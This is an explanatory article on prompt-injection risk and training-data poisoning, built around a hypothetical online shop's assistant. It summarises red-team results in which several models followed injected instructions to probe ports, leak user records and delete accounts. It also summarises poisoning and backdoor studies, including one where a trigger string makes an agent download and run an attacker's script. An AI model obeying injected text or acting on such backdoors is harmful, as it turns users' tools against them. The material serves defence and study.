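A fixed test set consists of attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers can train against it until their models get near-perfect scores, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with older benchmarks that both have since dropped. Real attackers try something else when an attack fails, and Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapt in this way get past defences that look strong against known attacks.

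Anthropic uses Shade because it improves its attacks as it goes. In the coding test, however, Shade practised on earlier models and then used what it had learned against Opus 5. The 0.56% might have been higher if Shade had practised on Opus 5 itself. Anthropic usually also pays outsiders to attack its newest model directly, but it was still setting up that programme when it released Opus 5.

The company also says its tests may exaggerate the danger, because its attackers can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This only partly applies to the shop. A customer can't see the shop's system prompt, but she can open her own account with the same vendor, build a similar assistant and practise there until she has a ticket that works, so her failed attempts would not appear in the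 shop's logs.

### One faulty application, seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested an application that relied on the model to refuse harmful instructions. They built TicketOracle, a concert website whose assistant answers questions about prices and reviews. The assistant's only tool, `fetch_event_data`, requests any URL it receives without checking the address and returns the result, which makes it vulnerable to server-side request forgery. An administrative service on the same machine accepts only local requests, so the tool can reach it even though outsiders can't reach it directly.

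The attacker has no account and no access to the internal network. She can chat with the assistant and post reviews, and she can guess the usual names of administrative pages. There were five attacks:

- Port probe: she asks the assistant to contact a particular port (a numbered entry point) on the server, and learns from the reply whether a program is listening there.
- Reading records: she has it fetch the list of users, including their addresses and phone numbers.
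- Deletion: she has it open an administrative page that deletes a user or an event.
- Blind request: she has it make a similar change through a page that returns nothing, so the reply doesn't reveal what happened.
- Planted review: she hides the instruction in a concert review and waits for somebody else to ask about the concert.

The researchers also tried prompt hardening, which means adding protective rules to the system prompt. They listed the permitted URLs and event names and instructed the model to refuse anything else, but did not change the tool. With the hardened prompt, every direct request through the chat failed on every model, so the table shows only the planted review results for that version. Each figure is the number of successes in ten attempts made in April 2026.

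| Model | Port probe | Reading records | Deletion | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
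| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models don't refuse more consistently when the harm is more serious. Gemini 3 Pro Preview never probed a port, which only reveals whether a program is running, but it carried out the deletion every time. It also refused every blind request, although those have the same effect on the application as the deletion. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 did nearly everything the attacker asked in the chat but never followed the planted review. Evidently, a model can resist injected text without refusing harmful users, and the reverse.

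After Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian hardened the prompt, the planted review's success rate against Llama rose from six in ten to ten in ten. They conclude that the hardening amplified the attack, but they had also changed the review. The new version claimed that the list of permitted URLs had been extended to include the administrative page, and that claim may have caused the increase instead. Either way, a customer's review overrode the list because the list was only text in the prompt. If `fetch_event_data` had checked the same list in code, the review could not have altered it.

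The experiment is small, and its design affects the numbers. All ten attempts took place in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and was likely to repeat them. Claude Opus 4.6 began with long explanations of why it wouldn't probe a port and ended with refusals of about one word. Its zero out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than refusals in ten separate conversations. Also, except with blind requests, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant repeated the result in its reply. If a model had deleted a user without mentioning it, the attack would have counted as a failure.

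### Changing the model without changing the code

TicketOracle had the same flaw in all seven cases. Nobody exploited it when the application ran on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, but every direct attack worked when it ran on Llama 3.3. The researchers reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that lets an application switch models without changing its code.

Suppose the shop had used Claude Opus 4.6 and given it `fetch_url` without an address check. A tester could have tried all five kinds of attack, seen only refusals, and closed the issue. If the shop later switched to Llama 3.3 to save money, a customer could have read internal pages by asking for them. The code for `fetch_url` would not have changed, so a team that runs security tests only after code changes would not have retested it.

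A newer model can also be easier to hijack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 5.9% of attempts to hijack Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a browser test without safeguards. Anthropic later reported 29.7% for Mythos 5 in what appears to be the same test.

Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing the model. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 had a failure rate of 7.03% when it reasoned before answering and 17.44% when it didn't. In the browser test, its failure rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without (17.8%).

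Resistance also depends on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6, which refused everything in TicketOracle, also withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A team that wants to use a resistance figure needs to measure it for its own model version, settings and tools, and again when any of them changes.

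### Why the NCSC expects the problem to last

David C wrote in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. Besides SQL injection, his argument covers cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, in which input overwrites a program's memory and can run as code. These flaws also come from treating data as instructions, and in each case engineers found ways to enforce a separation between the two. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags.

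Language models have no such enforcement, so David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that no comparable repair exists for a model, and that developers should instead reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

The results since then don't refute him, because a lower failure rate is no evidence that current models enforce the separation. Opus 5 resists attacks because of what it learned in training, and the evidence for its resistance is the number of attacks that failed. Even if every attack failed, another wording might work. The Decoder notes that OpenAI also conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

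If he is right, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. He recommends limiting what the system can do through deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

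In the shop, an assistant that has read a ticket could then do only what the customer could do. It could look up her order and request a refund, but a staff member would have to approve the payment. This is safe, but it takes away much of what the shop wanted from the assistant. Narrow tools such as `refund_item` are a compromise. They let the assistant do a little more than the customer can, and code limits the damage.

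David C also says that blocking known phrases doesn't work well because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early because attackers probably have to refine their attempts.

### How often, and how much

An access rule determines whether a caller may do something, no matter how often they ask or how they phrase the request. A model's resistance only affects how often a forbidden request gets through. A badly written access check may fail more often than Opus 5 does, but a developer can find the bug by reading the code, fix it, and know that the same request will fail from then on. The shop can't fix a vendor's model, and adding an instruction to the prompt might not help.

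The comparison with human staff also supports limits. Shops commonly cap what an employee may refund without a manager's approval, however honest the employee is. A lie that fools one employee may not fool the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Anthropic points out that a single hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

A more resistant model is still worth paying for. Suppose the shop receives 50 hostile tickets a month and its model follows 0.2% of them, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test. An attack would then succeed about once every ten months, though the shop's real rate could be quite different. A successful attack might cost the shop the price of a teapot if the model has `refund_item`, but the shop could lose all its orders if the model has `run_query` with full rights to the database.

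The shop's access rules can't prevent some harms, such as a false summary of a ticket. In these cases, a model that is more resistant to harmful instructions directly reduces the harm, and so does a staff member who reads the ticket before acting on the summary.

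## The assumption that the training data is clean

A model's resistance to hostile tickets comes from its training, so someone who can change the training data may be able to weaken it. Most teams never see the data behind the model they use, and a team that fine-tunes a model sees only what it adds. They assume the data is clean, often because somebody checked it. But "clean" can mean four different things:

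- The data is of good quality, meaning accurate, readable and suited to the task.
- Its provenance is known, meaning there is a record of where it came from and who could change it on the way.
- It hasn't changed since somebody collected it.
- Nobody wrote or altered it in order to manipulate the model.

A check usually covers one of these, and it is easy to take the other three for granted. The shop's training data could have any three and lack the fourth:

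| Training data | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| The shop exports honest tickets and stores them untouched, but half of the staff's replies follow last year's refund policy | Good quality |
| A former contractor left a file of excellent, honest tickets that nobody has edited since, but nobody knows which company they came from | Known provenance |
| A colleague corrects the spelling in last month's export and tells everyone | No change since collection |
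| A teapot maker uses its own verified accounts to send fifty clear, accurate complaints about a rival's teapots, so that the assistant will learn to advise against them | Freedom from manipulation |

Each of the fifty complaints is true, so a person reading them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The manipulation is in who sent them and how many there are.

### What a matching hash proves

In practice, any change to a file changes its hash, the kind of fingerprint that the shop keeps for its approved packages. If the shop hashes its ticket export on March 31 and gets the same result just before training, the file hasn't changed in between. The matching hash doesn't show whether what customers wrote before March 31 was clean. The shop also has to keep the hash somewhere safe, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash will pass the check.

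Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on, records a hash for every page it stores. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched it for pages that anti-AI tools had generated to mislead or waste the time of crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They checked each archived page against its hash before analysing it. The files were accurate copies, but the original pages already contained the anti-AI content.

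OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends hashing the entries of a dataset and keeping a chain of custody for it. For the shop, this could be a short record for each month's tickets:

- the dates the batch covers and the system it came from
- who could write to that system
- the hash, and who computed it
- each script that changed the batch, with the hash before and after
- every model version that trained on it

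The last item matters most when a batch turns out to be bad, because the shop can then look up which models were trained on it.

### Who can write to the training data

Training data reaches a model in several ways, and the people who can write to it are rarely the people who check it.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What it costs them | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages for pretraining | Site owners, people who buy expired domains, anyone who can edit or comment | Nothing for a comment; about $60 a year for a small share of some image datasets | Site moderators, then automatic filters |
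| Purchased or shared fine-tuning sets | The supplier, its annotators, anyone with access to the place where the files are stored | A job with the supplier, a stolen password, or a free account on a sharing site | The buyer, often by reading a sample |
| The application's own logs | Every customer | The time to write a ticket, perhaps the price of an order | Staff, who are checking something else |
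| User ratings | Everyone who can see the rating button | A click | Often nobody |
| Text generated by another model | Whoever trained that model, wrote its prompt or supplied what it read | Anything from one sentence to a training run | Filters and readers, who may have nothing to find |

The table leaves out the shop's help-centre articles because they are in a retrieval store, which the assistant searches but doesn't train on. If an article is false, the shop can correct the problem by deleting it. Poisoned pretraining data is much harder to correct and may require training a new model from scratch, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

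OWASP nevertheless recommends the same security controls for both, since both influence what the model does. Content can also pass from one to the other. If the assistant quotes the false article in a reply and a staff member closes the ticket, the quotation joins next month's training data and remains there even if the article is deleted.

### Web pages that change after someone has chosen them

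*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get data into a training set without access to the company that trains the model.

One attack targets large datasets of captioned images. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of these datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later, when some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can register an expired domain and serve a different image at the old address. Even if the maintainer checked the original image carefully, people who download the dataset after that get the attacker's image.

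At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets by spending no more than about $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Even on the day its maintainers released COYO-700M, an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because collecting them had taken nearly a year.

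To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one, recorded the requests and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of each original image, a downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. Six datasets have added such hashes since Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, harmless changes also fail the check. The researchers had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, many of which website owners had probably resized or saved in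 another format. The check also relies on the maintainer's list being trustworthy.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots, which Wikipedia made twice a month at the time of the study. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page soon afterwards.

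"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot by making each edit just before the article is copied, leaving little time for anyone to revert it. The researchers calculated this from the timing of snapshots and past corrections, without making any edits to test it. They expected limits on editing and blocked accounts to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

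Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would catch an edit that looks reasonable to the moderators.

### Comments that reach a web crawl

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set that Graf and colleagues used for comparison. They studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. An attacker can use a program to post comments on many sites without controlling any of them, but the comments help the attacker only if they get through the steps that turn web pages into training data.

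To estimate how many would, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with short planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction and filtering steps. Each percentage in the table is a share of what remained after the previous step.

| Step | Share remaining |
|---|---|
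| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes general rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, or one page in 750, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Most of the loss comes from pages without comments, which an attacker can skip. On pages with comments, the same figures imply that about one planted comment in 25 would get through. An attacker would have to post on roughly 6,300 such pages to place 250 documents, a number that matters in research on how much poisoned data an attack needs.

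That calculation favors the attacker because it assumes that every site accepts the comment and that no spam filter or moderator removes it before the crawler arrives. The researchers posted nothing on live sites and tested only one pipeline, and commercial model developers don't publish theirs. The researchers also tested advertisements, which hardly ever get into the crawled data because the crawler saves a page before its ads load.

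Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed nonsense strings but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims, such as a claim that one car brand is better than another. A more direct defence is to treat comments differently from the article above them, for instance by removing them during text extraction. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and examine new comments more closely.

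### Poison Fountain

Both studies show what an attacker could do, and some people are trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a web service released in December 2025, generates false text and faulty code for AI crawlers to collect. Website owners who take part configure their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider movement's goal as feeding future AI systems bad information until they become less useful.

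Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About two thirds contained an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. They then ran the responses through published filtering pipelines. The code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. The pass rate for text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the pipeline.

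When pipelines did remove text, they usually did so because of its format, and most removals came from a rule that also rejects genuine technical documentation. One quality classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's false text, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. These filters measure whether text resembles good text, and the false text does. A list of known bad hashes wouldn't catch it either, because Poison Fountain generates new text for each request.

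None of this shows that Poison Fountain has harmed a model. The researchers found 14 of its documents in Common Crawl, all from the developer's own site, and didn't train a model on any of them. The code result also applies only if someone uploads the code to public repositories, where most of the code in training sets comes from. The researchers found one page from a different tool, Nepenthes, in FineWeb, a training set that developers use. The version of FineWeb they searched ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so it couldn't have contained any Poison Fountain documents.

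### Fine-tuning sets from someone else

A buyer who checks a fine-tuning set by reading a sample can miss planted examples, even though the set is much smaller than a web crawl. Suppose the shop buys 50,000 customer-service conversations and an employee of the supplier has planted 50 of them. If the shop reads 500 at random, it has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one planted conversation, and the reader would still have to recognise it.

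A model could read all 50,000, but it may not judge them well. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same criteria that three people had used to find faults in Poison Fountain's output. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The people's agreement with one another was 0.92, while the models' agreement with the people ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

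A hash from the supplier shows that the shop received the file the supplier meant to send. The supplier's record of who wrote the conversations, and who could edit them, would be more informative. For a dataset on a public sharing site, the shop should download a fixed version and keep a copy, because whoever controls the account can replace the files later.

### The shop's own tickets

Developers tend to trust their own logs more than anything from the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes data for the later stages of training as "usually privately curated and safe". The shop's tickets are private but not necessarily safe, because customers wrote them.

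Each closed ticket becomes a training example. The customer's message is the input, and the reply that staff approved is the target output. A customer therefore writes the input and can influence the output by what she asks for.

Suppose a group of customers sends forty tickets over a month. Each concerns a real order, mentions a "blue ribbon parcel" and politely asks staff to put the word PINEAPPLE in the reply so that the customer can find the email later. The request is odd but harmless, so the staff comply. The shop now has forty examples in which a message containing "blue ribbon parcel" gets a reply containing PINEAPPLE, and next month's model may learn the connection, though forty examples may not be enough.

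A staff member checked each ticket to see whether the customer was satisfied. Each of them saw at most a few of the forty tickets, and nobody had asked them whether the tickets should be used to train a model. The tickets are well written and unchanged, and the shop knows which account sent each one, so the export would look clean by three of the four meanings.

The shop can make this harder without reading every ticket again:

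- Closing a ticket shouldn't automatically approve it for training. A separate step can select examples, with a limit on how many come from any one customer, address or payment card.
- A script can list phrases that are rare in earlier months but appear this month in tickets from several customers. It would find "blue ribbon parcel" as well as many harmless things, such as the name of a new product.
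- Staff can remove or rewrite parts of a reply that exist only because a customer asked for them.
- The shop can wait a month before using a ticket, which leaves time for complaints and fraud reports to arrive.

How easily the shop can correct a bad batch of tickets also depends on how it retrains. If it fine-tunes last month's model further each time, whatever that model learned from the forty tickets may carry over. If it starts from the vendor's original model each month and trains on all approved tickets, it can drop the forty and retrain. That takes more computing time, but it makes the correction almost as easy as fixing a bad help-centre article, as long as the shop knows which tickets to drop.

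### Ratings

Many applications let users rate replies, and developers can use the ratings to train the model to produce more replies of the kind that people liked. OWASP says these feedback datasets need version control and restricted access, like other things that shape a model's behaviour. These controls stop someone from altering stored ratings, but a dishonest user can still submit false ones.

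If the shop trained the assistant on customers' ratings of its replies, a group could approve every reply that offered a refund without asking for a photo. Each rating would look like an honest opinion, with no text to inspect. Many honest customers would rate the replies the same way, so the assistant could become too generous even without an attack. It would be safer to count only a few ratings per customer and have staff judge separately whether each reply followed the refund policy.

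In a more targeted attack, the attacker supplies examples in which the request contains a secret word and the harmful reply is rated higher. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 examples from a published attack of this kind, along with clean versions of them, through text filters. The shares of poisoned and clean examples that passed differed by at most about six percentage points, and in some pipelines more of the poisoned ones passed.

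### Text written by another model

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). This is the hard case because the teacher's output can be clean in all four senses and still pass on something the developer doesn't want.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the original experiment, as described in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used a system prompt to make a teacher model prefer owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, without the system prompt, and the student also came to prefer owls, even though a person reading the training data would see only numbers.

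The effect appeared when the teacher and the student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Under certain conditions, if two models start from the same weights (the numbers that make up a model), training one on the other's output moves its weights in a similar direction, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that part of the signal is specific to each model. The internal changes that produce a trait in one model help that model predict its own output more reliably than they help another model predict the same output.

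*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition more systematically on small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The researchers trained each student on numbers from a teacher that favoured a particular animal, and compared it with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
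|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually much weaker. The percentages also depend on the training settings the researchers tried. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports that a poisoning attack derived from subliminal learning worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which trained on it, and that it survived all eleven data-level defences tested.

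Other researchers doubt that the original effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all of a very small model, so LoRA can't be the entire explanation.

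Dubiński and colleagues found that number sequences can pass on more complicated behaviour than a harmless fondness for owls. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which carry much more information than the finished text. Someone who buys a file of text doesn't receive those probabilities, and the researchers warn that the strength of the effect varies a lot with the set-up.

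The shop meets the same-base condition without intending to. Its assistant drafts many of the replies that staff approve, and those replies train the next version of the same model. Suppose the shop discovers in May that forty tickets from March were poisoned. Removing them from the training set may not be enough, because the model trained on them drafted replies throughout April, and those drafts might carry some of what it learned. Nobody has shown this happening in a business like the shop, and the effect could well be too weak to notice among thousands of edited replies. Still, recording which model version drafted each reply takes little effort, and it would let the shop leave out everything the affected version wrote and retrain on replies that its staff wrote themselves.

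## The assumption that poisoned data would be diluted, trained away or noticed

A team can accept that some of its model's training data is hostile and still not worry. It may assume that a few bad documents should make no difference among billions of good ones, that later training on clean data should remove anything the model does learn from them, and that somebody should notice whatever survives, either in the data or in the model's behaviour.

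Most researchers who test these beliefs plant backdoors, such as one that links "blue ribbon parcel" to PINEAPPLE, because backdoors are easy to measure. The researchers train a model on a known amount of poisoned data, put the trigger in test prompts, and count how often the behaviour appears.

### Dilution

People who expect poisoned data to be diluted assume that training works like averaging, so that doubling the clean data would halve both the poisoned share and its effect.

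In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether larger training sets dilute poisoned data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including all those of the two larger sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing time efficiently, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger with gibberish, at random through each training set. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish.

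The study measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, though it should have been far weaker on the largest if the share of poisoned data mattered most. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the attack still worked about equally well. This suggests the result didn't depend on larger models learning from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean data.

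Clean data probably doesn't dilute poisoned data because training consists of many small adjustments. Each poisoned document adjusts the model's prediction of what follows the trigger. A clean document without the trigger contains no example of what follows it, so it does little to reverse that adjustment. In further experiments on Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into one batch, the group of texts used for a single adjustment, the model needed more of these samples to learn the behaviour. They suspect that it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments.

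Fine-tuning showed the same pattern, which matters more to the shop. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. A formula that fits the results is:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here *n* is the size of the training set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the requirement clearly grows very slowly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor took between 50 and 90 examples to pass 80%, whether the set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The size of each correction made more difference than the size of the set, and changing it on sets of 1,000 moved the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

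The shop's forty "blue ribbon parcel" tickets may therefore or may not be enough for such an attack to work. Adding ten thousand honest tickets would hardly change the odds. Limiting how many examples come from any one customer would help more, because it reduces the number of poisoned tickets.

### Later training

After pretraining, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns from example conversations, and often through direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is better. If all this data is clean, training on it might overwrite a backdoor the model learned from web data. Some experiments support this and others don't.

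For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. They tested four attacks, meant to make the model produce gibberish, make false claims, comply with harmful requests or reveal its prompt. Three of the four still had a measurable effect after clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. According to Souly and colleagues, the harmful-request attack mostly disappeared. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

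Souly and colleagues had more success at removing backdoors. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. As a stand-in for safety training, they then fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which brought the backdoor's success rate in Pythia close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT.

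Later training may remove behaviours it contradicts, which would fit most of these results. English answers to German questions contradict a habit of switching to German. Ordinary safety training contradicts compliance with harmful requests, the attack that mostly disappeared in the study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Safety training contains nothing about gibberish after a rare trigger, so that behaviour can survive. But this isn't a reliable rule, since Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors persisted through safety training, especially in larger models.

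If the shop learned that some customers had trained its assistant to write PINEAPPLE, it could add a hundred training tickets in which a customer asks for the word and gets a normal reply without it. That might work, but the shop would have to know what behaviour to correct. Training on a month of ordinary teapot tickets would correct it much more slowly, if at all.

### A backdoor that runs a command

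Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent take a harmful action even after later training on clean data. They built command-line agents, which turn a user's request into computer commands. The models used the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned documents made up 0.1% of that text. The researchers then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

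The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the agent only has to learn one fixed command.

Hu and colleagues compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. People who work with that company's files would type such paths themselves, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything after the poisoning.

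The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger. They mainly report the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 runs contained the malicious command. The table also gives the average share of individual runs that contained it.

| Model size | Ordinary string, within 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, within 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
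|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figures apply to an attacker who can reach many users, while a person who makes a single request faces the single-try rate. Each figure is an average over three training runs, whose results sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

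The difference between the two triggers may also partly reflect the prompts. The ordinary string appeared in setup requests, where running a downloaded script can be a natural step. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded any that involved downloading or installing. Models trained without poisoned data never issued the malicious command on either set of prompts, so the poisoning caused the behaviour, though the setup requests may have made it more likely.

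The clean training didn't remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary string's 32-try rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The developer's own clean SFT data taught it that format, which let the backdoor work more often.

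The result depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% in the table, while documents that imitated a dialogue in which an assistant obeyed the rule led to 3.2%. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. The researchers suggest that imitated dialogues teach the model a way of replying, which later dialogues overwrite, while prose teaches it a supposed fact that nothing in the later training corrects. The more effective form is also harder to filter out, because a false statement in a technical note is harder to search for than dialogue formatting.

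However, a poisoned share of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, or about half a million documents at the average length in the researchers' smaller experiments. If one in 25 website comments succeeds, as Graf and colleagues' figures imply, an attacker who relied on them would need to post more than 12 million.

### Two similar budgets with different results

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, with one training run for each setting. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try rate fell from 20.0% in the run with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The higher rate with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 is probably noise, which is how the researchers explain it. Every run with 250 documents had a rate of zero.

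In the run with 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so the two results can look like measurements of the same threshold.

| | Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Hu and colleagues, lowest rate with any success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tokens | About 420,000 | About 500,000 |
| Share of training data | 0.00016% for the largest model | 0.0005% |
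| Model size | 600 million to 13 billion | 4 billion |
| Behaviour | Gibberish | One particular command |
| When they tested it | After pretraining | After three further stages of clean training |
| Result | Broken text at every size | 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries; 0.07% of single tries |

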